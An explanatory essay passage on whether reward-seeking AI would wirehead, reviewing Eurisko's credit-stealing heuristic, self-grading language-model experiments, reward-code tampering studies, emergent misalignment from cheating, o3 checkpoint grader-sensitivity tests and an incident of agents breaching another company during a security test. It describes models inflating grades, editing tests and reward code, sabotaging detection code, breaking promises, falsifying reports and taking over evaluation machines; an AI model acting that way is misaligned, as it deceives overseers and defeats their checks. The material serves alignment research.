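Researchers put these agents in the simulations and gave them no way to choose between staying and leaving. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no model of its reward or of a world beyond the predictor. The evolutionary algorithm had kept the weights with which it survived longest. These experiments therefore cannot test the third premise of the retreat argument, that an agent would choose the shortcut by its own standards.

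Agents trained inside learned simulations do give some support to the second premise, that setting the quantity is easier than earning it, because training in an imperfect simulation often turns up easy rewards that no one was looking for. But the errors that make rewards easy also make the simulation worse as practice. An agent that builds a world model to help it find real diamonds therefore has reason to correct those errors. Only an agent that cared about its simulated score would have reason to leave them.

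The researchers exposed the exploits by judging success outside the simulation. If Kieto had judged his policies by their simulated reward, he could have kept the ones that had stopped winning. An agent alone in a simulation would have no outside check unless it wanted one.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, mentions a case closer to the delusion box, in which an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. Unlike the Doom controller, this agent could create the false picture by its own actions. But it could have learned the habit by trial and error, without any foresight. A better test would need a program that can understand how its work is scored and has some control over the scoring, as some language models have had.

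## Programs that mark their own work: from Eurisko to language models

Programs had some control over their own scores long before language models existed. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, a program that would learn by discovery. People typed in its first concepts and rules of thumb, and Eurisko altered and combined them to make new ones, then rated the results. One of the first rules it made rose almost to the highest possible rating by taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

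### How a rule earned its rating

Lenat called the rules heuristics. One was to look for a more general version of any operation that had often succeeded. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper, explains that the program stored concepts and heuristics in the same format, as units made up of labelled slots. The Worth slot held a rating from 0 to 1,000. The MyCreator slot named the person who had typed the unit in or the heuristic that had produced it.

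The ratings changed with the evidence. One unit described the energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller, and began with a Worth of 500. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. A separate slot, MyWorth, rated how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and found little.

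Eurisko also kept track of which heuristics deserved credit. In the log of a run from March 1981, Lenat (1981) recorded tasks and the heuristics behind them. For instance, Eurisko credited heuristic H7 for a task to find examples of perfect squares, which had a priority of 825. Another heuristic looked up the creators of new concepts and could delete a creator that had led to a lot of garbage, once its Worth had fallen to 175 or below. When several heuristics suited a task and were otherwise tied, Eurisko preferred the one with the higher Worth.

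A heuristic called H59 exploited this system and quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well, so he monitored it closely. He found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

A simplified example shows how a heuristic can raise its Worth by taking credit for concepts it didn't produce. Suppose a heuristic's Worth is the average Worth of everything credited to it. A heuristic credited only with the concepts it produced, two rated 900 and eight rated 200, gets 340. A heuristic that produces no concepts and adds its name only to those already rated 900 gets 900.

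Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, writes that H59 had in effect "learned how to cheat". The phrase suggests more understanding than the heuristic needed. Eurisko made new heuristics by altering old ones, sometimes at random, and kept those with good ratings. A variant that happened to put its own name on other heuristics' work would get good ratings even if nothing in the program represented the idea of cheating.

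The ratings were ordinary data that the program could rewrite. In the 1981 log, Eurisko made variants of its units by changing one slot at a time. In three cases the slot was Worth, and the rating fell from 300 to 26 in one case, 283 in another and 272 in the third. But a heuristic that wrote 999 into its own Worth slot would have reached the top rating more directly than H59 did.

Lenat found this kind of trick very hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify, and left the heuristics unchanged.

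### Cheating at research and winning at war

Eurisko also exploited loopholes of a different kind, in the rules of the game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets then fight. Eurisko's fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

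This was reward hacking but not wireheading, because the fleet did win its battles and the rules for deciding the winner worked as written. H59, by contrast, made no discoveries and falsified the record on which its rating depended, which is wireheading in a very small system.

H59 did not withdraw from anything, however, because it still depended on other heuristics to make the discoveries credited to it. If they had all copied it, there would have been no discoveries to credit to any of them. H59 also did nothing to protect its position, and Eurisko in general did not tend to protect its rules. For example, one of the first heuristics the program eliminated was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed.

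For decades the main source for these stories was Lenat himself, because he kept the source code private and later said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding the code in a Stanford archive in late 2023, among files of Lenat's that were unlocked after he died. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes, so it may now be possible to see how readily it produces rules like H59.

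### When inflating the grade beats doing the task

Self-assessment is now common in language model training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and the criticism helps to produce training data. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) examines the extreme case, in which a model's grade for its own answer is its reward.

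They first worked out when an ideal agent would prefer to manipulate the measurement. The agent's reward depends on what a measuring device reports, while its designers care about the true state of the world. An ordinary task action can change the report only by changing the world. A wireheading action changes the report directly. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and there are three assumptions:

- The wireheading action always brings an average reward of 1.
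- No task action brings an average reward above *r*, which is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every state.

Let γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the value now of a reward of 1 one step later. An agent that always wireheads gets

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No policy can do better, because 1 is the largest reward there is. An agent that does the task once and then follows the best policy gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Wireheading is therefore better by at least

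1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*,

which is always more than zero. With *r* = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, wireheading at every step is worth 10, while doing the task once first is worth at most 9.8.

Africa and Ting apply this to a language model by treating each action as a pair, an answer and a grade. If the grade is the reward, any answer with a grade of 1 is optimal, whether the answer is good or nonsense. The model therefore has a reason to inflate its grade, but no reason to do the task or to neglect it.

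The result depends largely on assuming that nobody checks the grader and that inflating grades carries no penalty. Suppose instead that an audit catches each inflated grade with probability *q*, and that the agent receives no further reward once caught. With γ = 0.9, inflating every grade is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − *q*)), while honest work at 0.8 per step is worth 8. If the audit catches 5% of inflated grades, inflation is worth only 6.9, and honest work is better whenever the audit catches more than about 2.8%. The result also concerns the best possible policy, which a real training process may not find.

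### What two small models learned

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

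There were three conditions:

- Control: the model answered, and the external score was its reward.
- Honest: the model answered and then graded its answer, but the external score was still its reward.
- Selfgrade: the model did the same two steps with the same prompt, and its grade was its reward.

The last two conditions differ only in what sets the reward. If grades rise further in Selfgrade than in Honest, the cause is the model's control over its reward, since the models in both conditions had to grade themselves.

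Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training algorithm compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards. It made the model's output more likely if the reward was above the average and less likely if it was below. Suppose the average is 0.6 and the model gives itself a grade of 0.9. The algorithm then reinforces that output with a strength of 0.3, and over many rounds the grades rise until they reach the maximum. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand where its reward comes from.

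When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition both were about 0.20. The algorithm may have made the summaries worse, because it adjusted the answer and the grade together. A poor summary that happened to come before a high grade would have become more likely along with the grade.

Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Control over the reward therefore added about 0.37, but most of the inflation was present without it. Some of that may be due to how accuracy was measured, because ROUGE gives low scores to sensible summaries that are worded differently from the reference. A model that grades such a summary 0.7 is not necessarily as overconfident as the gap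 implies.

Inflation on film reviews was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. This is cleaner evidence that the reward caused the inflation, although the effect is smaller.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because a model can expect little reward from grading itself honestly on an ambiguous task, which makes a guaranteed 1 more attractive early in training. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that grades stop at 1, so a model with 80% accuracy can inflate its average by at most 0.20, while one with 5% accuracy can inflate it by up to 0.95.

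Llama largely abandoned its tasks in the Selfgrade condition, but Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models might treat honest work and wireheading as two sources of reward to add together. But accuracy earned no reward in this condition, so it is more likely that Mistral kept an ability it already had because nothing in the training discouraged it.

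The experiment shows that a model will learn to inflate its grade when the grade is its reward and nobody checks it. It gives much less evidence about how a model would find such an opportunity. As with Olds's rats, the experimenters built and connected the shortcut, so the second premise of the retreat argument, that setting the quantity is easier than earning it, was true by design. Grade inflation is also about the simplest form of manipulation, and larger models might resist it or do it less conspicuously.

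Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation, and this may be enough for models of this size. Africa and Ting warn that it may not be for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could realise that people read its grades when deciding whether to deploy it or what to train it on next, and inflate them for that reason. It would then be trying to influence events outside the training process rather than retreating from them.

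### From flattery to editing the reward code

In the self-grading experiment, the model's reward rose every time it inflated its grade. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained on mild forms of gaming would go on to a serious form that nobody had rewarded. They trained an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly blatant ways. It could score well on the first task by agreeing with a user's politics, and on a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished.

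They then gave the model a task it had never trained on, in which it could read and edit a mock-up of the code that calculated its reward. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A control model, trained to be helpful but not on the series of gameable tasks, never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have changed its reward about 137 times.

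The difference is far too large to be chance, so the earlier training had generalised. Retraining the model to behave well on the first tasks made reward tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. But the experimenters had designed the tasks to encourage this progression, and the model is now several generations old.

These 45 trials come closer than the self-graded summaries to meeting the retreat argument's third premise, which requires an agent to discover the shortcut and choose it by its own standards. The model had to read the code, work out what it did and edit it, and in a published example it wrote in its working notes about wanting the function to return a high reward. But it had the same access in every trial and left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of them.

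### Cheating in realistic training

Anthropic later studied reward hacking in tasks like those it uses to train its Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew allowed such cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program stop before the tests had run and report success.

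The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse in tests of quite different behaviour, although nobody had trained it or told it to misbehave in those ways. It hid its aims, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with fictional attackers. When they asked it to work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of trials.

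After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still often misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It worked better to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The harm therefore seems to have come less from the high scores than from the model learning to do something it took to be forbidden.

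This result counts against Manheim's idea that hackable rewards act as a safety valve. He expected a system that could tamper with its reward to stop trying to change the world in other ways, but in this experiment cheating and other misbehaviour increased together. His idea could still hold for a system with permanent control of its reward, which Anthropic's model never had because it had to cheat again on every task.

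Developers have since made cheating rarer in some of their models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Several other developers' models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, had rates above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 50 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat about twice every five days, and at 4.1% it would cheat about twice a day.

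### Reaching outside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went outside their test environment and obtained the answers from another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) also presents the incident as an attempt to get a higher score.

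A test environment is a small artificial world with a score attached. The agents left it because something outside would raise their score, which matters for the argument that agents would retreat from the outside world.

### Which of these systems wireheaded

The incident was reward hacking but probably not wireheading, because the agents sought correct answers, and a scoring routine that gives marks for correct answers would have been working as designed. At the other extreme, the model in Denison and colleagues' experiment rewrote the reward function itself, though only in a mock-up. Anthropic's programming tasks fall in between. A program that stops before the tests run interferes with the scoring, but one that exploits weak tests does not.

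The self-graded models are harder to classify. Africa and Ting call the inflation wireheading because the model manipulates the measurement of its work. One could object that the model manipulated nothing and the experimenters simply chose a bad objective, since they made the grade the reward and the model learned to produce what they rewarded. Both descriptions are accurate, and under either one the model's reward no longer depends on its work, which is what the retreat argument requires.

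These systems inflated a grade, or tried to, within a task that somebody else had set. None built a simulated environment for itself, but they had little opportunity to withdraw from the task. In Africa and Ting's experiment, each round consisted of one answer and one grade before the next example, so a model had no future reward to secure and no other environment to enter. The absence of withdrawal in such short tasks is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if it controlled its reward for years.

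The experiments provide a better reason to doubt the simulation version of the argument. When a system can write down its own grade, recording a false 1 takes almost no computation, while simulating a world in which it earns the 1 takes a great deal and brings no more reward. A system whose only goal was the number would have no use for the simulation. A system would need a simulation only if its goal required something a number can't replace, such as winning chess games. Whether training gives language models goals about reward at all is a separate question.

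## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints: whether training produces models that want reward

Training can raise a model's reward without making the model want reward, as it may have done in Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment. The retreat argument requires a model that pursues reward itself, even when doing so no longer means doing the task.

### How reward changes a network

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a trained network but does not generally become its aim. An interviewer raised this doubt with Cohen, using the example of dog breeding. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

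Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as a rule to grab anything that looks like trash. When the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because its decisions come from computations about trash, the only ones training has strengthened. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent would enjoy.

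The present-goal reply implies that a robot with foresight would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons and put less trash in the can. Turner thinks the same reasoning explains why most people don't wirehead. His colleague Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still want control of the button, even if it didn't want reward, to stop anyone from changing its values.

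Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies the reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

He does describe one way for an agent to become a reward optimiser. Reward reinforces the thoughts the agent was already having when it arrived, so an agent that was thinking about reward will gradually come to care more about it. For example, someone who eats a pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be will have that thought reinforced, rather than the thoughts about friends they might have had instead.

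### An action that was never tried

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, adjusts a network after each action like this:

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, α for the size of the adjustment, and R for the reward that followed *a*, the action the agent took in situation *s*. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave that action, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction to move the weights to make it more likely. The formula doesn't include the rewards that other actions would have brought.

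Suppose the robot has only two actions, putting trash away for a reward of 1 and pressing its own button for a reward of 10. Its policy has a single weight θ, and it presses the button with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). With α = 0.2, the updates are:

- after pressing the button, θ rises by 0.2 × 10 × (1 − *p*)
- after putting trash away, θ falls by 0.2 × 1 × *p*

If the robot starts with a 1% chance of pressing the button, its first three presses raise that chance to about 7%, 32% and 65%, ignoring the small falls in between, and pressing soon becomes a habit. But if it starts with a one-in-a-million chance and trains for 10,000 rounds, it has only about a 1% chance of pressing the button even once. If it never does, the reward of 10 has no effect on it, and each piece of trash it puts away makes pressing slightly less likely.

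Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough. Turner points out that an agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents don't explore that way. If an agent might hit the button by accident early in training, he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effect of pressing it.

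The argument is weaker than the two-action example suggests, because reinforcing one action in a large network also changes the probability of other actions that the network represents similarly. Denison and colleagues' model sometimes edited its own reward code after they had rewarded it only for milder kinds of gaming. So although an agent that has never wireheaded hasn't been trained to want wireheading, it may have been trained to want something similar.

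### Agents that plan, and models that know about training

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a world model to predict the results of each action. The essay therefore doesn't cover agents that plan by predicted reward, such as the one in the AIXIjs demonstration. That agent headed for the blue tile without ever having stood on it, because its planner could calculate the tile's reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead, but he doubts that AIXI is the limit of any system that people would produce by reinforcement learning.

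The boundary between the two kinds of agent is not firm, because a model-free method can produce a network that does its own reasoning about reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A network with no record of past rewards will learn to pull the left lever while it is rewarded, and will keep pulling it after the reward moves to the right. If the network receives its recent rewards as input, training will favour switching levers after a few failures. The network will still follow the reward between levers after training has stopped and its weights are fixed, at least within the game it learned.

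Turner's account is even harder to apply to language models, because they have read about reinforcement learning before their own begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they are already able to have. Turner says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from such a model. He also allows that a wide range of tasks could favour thinking about reward. For example, a model that writes sonnets and solves mazes needs rhyme only for the sonnets, but working out how someone will score the result helps with both.

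Developers have since found models that think in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects several examples. Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its work accordingly. Anthropic also found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Steering the model away from this representation changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training.

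Some models also reason about how training affects them. *Misaligned!*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an Apollo Research report on Z.ai's model GLM-5.3. In one or two of every thousand trials, GLM-5.3 reasoned that a misaligned action during training could be reinforced and so become more likely later. Turner's robot reasoned about its button in much the same way. Apollo Research finds GLM-5.3's reasoning worrying because a model with bad values could use the same reasoning to protect those values.

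### Several motives that earn the same reward

Developers can't determine a model's motives just from the high reward it earns throughout training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris based their 2025 behavioural selection model on this point. In their model, training strengthens or weakens a motive according to the reward earned by the actions it leads to, and developers deploy a model that has done well enough. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore do equally well, even if they would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

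A coding model could pass every test its developers set for several reasons. It may want a high score, it may want to be the model they deploy, or it may have a long-term aim that deployment would serve. It may also have only a large collection of habits that together lead it to pass tests.

Mallen develops the idea in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected for use, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants to be selected only as a means to a further goal. Mallen suggests that training may favour fitness-seekers because a schemer has to keep reminding itself why it is behaving well. These reminders never improve its score, so training may remove them and leave a model that wants selection for its own sake. He considers it far from certain that training will produce fitness-seekers at all.

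The motives part company when high reward now would cost the model its future use:

| Motive | What the model wants | Takes full reward now if it will then never be deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | A high score on the current task | Yes |
| Return on the action | High reward following its present action | Yes |
| Influence in deployment | To be the model that does the work | No |
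| Scheming | A long-term goal that deployment would serve | No |

Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. It can be shorter or longer than a conversation. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode. An episode's length matters a great deal to the danger Cohen described, in which an agent seizes resources to protect its reward. A model that expects its reward after one small programming job has no time to take over anything, but a model that regards its whole period of use as a single episode might have enough.

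The return on an action is the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ sets how quickly later rewards lose value. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task. If they don't discount it, every action has the same return, and a model that cares only about its present action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. The two can behave differently if developers also rate individual steps, or if a quirk of the algorithm limits how much each action can be reinforced. Mallen thinks a model that cares only about its present action may be safer, since no model could take over the world with one action. But he has little confidence in this, because the model might cooperate with itself from one action to the next.

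A model that seeks reward on the current episode would wirehead if it could. Mallen expects that if it found a bug that let it overwrite the reward used in training, it would use the bug even if its code failed every test and the score in the logs stayed low. A model that wants influence would give up the reward if taking it might lead developers to replace it. As long as they could replace it, it would have to keep doing useful work rather than retreat. Mallen worries about what it would do once nobody could remove it.

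It is less clear how a reward-seeker would behave in ordinary use, when nobody is rewarding it. Mallen thinks it might act as if it were still in training, however strong the evidence that it was not, or its other motives might take over. He expects real models to have a mixture of motives, and he doubts that a wish for reward would survive much reflection, because the idea of reward is hard to apply to unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that completely controlled the process that rewards it would have to decide what counted as its reward.

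### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what a model believed about the grader and checking whether its behaviour followed. They use "grader" to mean the automated process that scores a model, whether in training, in an evaluation or as a monitor in use. They call a model a reward-seeker if its behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader.

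Højmark and colleagues used further training to give the model beliefs about the grader's preference, rather than stating the preference in the prompt, because capable models tend to suspect a test. In one trial, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. They used a language model to write thousands of invented documents, including academic papers, news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader had a certain preference. The documents never showed a model acting on that preference, so the trained model had no example to copy.

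Most of the preferences were matters of taste in the programming language Python: whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop.

Early trials showed that a belief about the grader alone was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts using them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. So Højmark and colleagues gave the grader an opponent. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference in behaviour the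 grader gap:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

In the first term, the grader G prefers a feature *f*, such as comprehensions, and the opponent D prefers the alternative. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. Each rate is the share of answers in which that copy of the model used *f*. If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

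For averages over several tests, Højmark and colleagues took the difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate. This scale gives more weight to changes near 100%, where a rate has little room to rise. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, while a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5.

### Checks on models with known motives

The measurement would be worthless if it favoured the grader for every model. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap pointed to the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, because the original model leaned that way and training had only partly offset it. A change in the gap is therefore easier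 to interpret than the size of a single gap.

Højmark and colleagues ran a more independent check on two models that had already learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained them on programming tasks in which they could earn reward by editing the files that tested their code. The check compared each model before and after that training, using the preference for comprehensions. The average gap rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which had taken to cheating less readily.

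The invented documents did not mention editing test files, so a model that had learned only that trick would not be expected to change its use of comprehensions. The wider gap suggests that both models, especially gpt-oss-120b, had learned more generally to do what graders reward.

### From early to late in o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The checkpoints were copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve the model's abilities. None had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

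The experiment set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on programming style against one another, which made six pairs. A model should have little reason to care about the law. Each pair was tested on three matters of taste, in two directions for each, so every checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies. Each copy then took 14 sets of coding tests.

Averaged over all the tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late in training against every opponent. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The grader's advantage grew clearly on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise. The growth was smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

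Højmark and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the growth, including that later checkpoints remembered the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for it. If o3 had favoured the grader from the start, better memory would have made that preference more visible without strengthening it. The flat results for the other pairs can't rule this out on their own, since a model that cares equally about users and leadership would have a gap of zero however good its memory.

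The evidence about growth is also limited because it all comes from a single training run and most of the tasks were short. The extra training could also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. But when Højmark and colleagues repeated one version of the procedure five times on a smaller model, the results varied by only four to six points, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

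### A promise to a supervisor

Preferring comprehensions is harmless, but Højmark and colleagues also tested whether a model's honesty depended on the grader. They wrote one set of documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and a second set that swapped those preferences. They then gave the models a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the permissions it needed, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

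| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises before it was trained on the documents, and training it to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed how often it did so. When it was trained to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it was honest most of the time. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying figures in a report to a regulator.

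In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then concluded that the grader would run the tests and mark a failure, so it made the promise and immediately broke it without telling the user. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, but it shows that the model could consider the developers' wishes and still choose to satisfy the grader.

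This is better evidence for the first premise of the retreat argument than the self-graded summaries were, because the model followed its belief about reward in a situation where the reward differed from what its developers wanted. It does not show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. A model that hoped to avoid being changed by training, or to be chosen for deployment, would also give the grader what it rewards, and the measurement does not distinguish between these motives.

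The model also showed no tendency to withdraw. It broke its promise to finish the coding task, and the tests gave it no way to get the reward without doing the work. Its focus on the grader made it try harder to complete the task. If anything, the result is a warning about agents that pursue their tasks too hard.

A model's interest in graders may also be limited to situations that resemble training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the most easily hacked tasks they could find and nicknamed it Hacker Opus. It often cheated on graded tasks, but it was as reliable as an ordinary Claude model in refusing to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do both by telling it that a grader would score its answer and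 putting that grader in plain view.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that learning to cheat made a model misbehave much more widely, so the two experiments gave different results on how far the misbehavior spreads. Hacker Opus still shows that a model can seek reward in one setting and have other priorities elsewhere. Such an agent might seek reward whenever it noticed a grader, but otherwise have no interest in looking for one.

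### Offering a model its own reward

Mallen describes a more direct "honest test," in which developers put a model in an isolated container and truthfully offer it full control of its own weights and training process. They see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should do so, even if it knows the developers will then decide not to deploy it, while a model that wants to be deployed should decline.

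The model may not believe the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it touches the reward and then train it not to do so again. Suppose honest work would earn it 0.8, control of the reward would earn it 1, and an interruption would leave it with nothing. A model that wants reward should then accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be genuine. If honest work would earn only 0.3, the offer would need to be only more than 30% likely to be genuine. A refusal from a model that does well at its work would therefore be weak evidence about what it wants.

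Developers could make the offer more believable by keeping their word over many such tests, or by training models to trust them. Mallen isn't sure either would work. Invented documents like those in the o3 study might also help, although Højmark and colleagues expect that more advanced models may notice when someone has altered their beliefs.

Training against the test could also make it useless. If developers train a model to refuse the offers, it may learn only that they are a trick, and it will then refuse them whatever its goals. If developers repeatedly select against models that visibly seek reward, they could end up with models that seek influence and hide it. Mallen thinks competition would tempt companies to do this, because a company that finds a reward-seeker must use a model it knows is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals.

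An honest test would be the nearest thing yet to an experiment on the retreat argument, since the model would have the shortcut available and choose for itself whether to take it. What it did after taking control would matter as much as that choice. Mallen mentions that developers could offer a model a kind of retirement in an isolated data centre, where it could do whatever it liked with its own weights. This resembles the good outcome in the retreat argument, but he points out that the developers would still have no useful AI. They would have to train another, which might not be satisfied with the same arrangement.

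### Models that want high scores

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By November 2026 he had concluded that modern reward training produces the wrong motive. In an introduction to the published version of Christiano's 2026 Hinton Lectures, Rob Wiblin summarises him as claiming that current methods produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. If developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

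Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish report on the first lecture, compares such a model to a pupil who gets the answers to a test and never learns the material. Christiano's main example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a security test. The agents stole answers, interfered with logs and took over the computers running their evaluation. The takeover makes the incident more like wireheading than theft alone would be, because agents that control their evaluation could set their own scores.

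*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) paraphrases Christiano as saying that models trained quickly will by default want high scores in their training environments and will carry that wish into the real world. Turner's essay points the other way, but it conflicts with Christiano's view less than it seems to, because Turner was writing about networks that start with no idea of reward, and he granted that an agent already motivated by reward could become more so. The o3 checkpoints started with a great deal of knowledge about how people train models, and their sensitivity to the grader increased during training. The evidence now favours Christiano for models of this kind, though it comes mostly from coding tasks and models without safety training.

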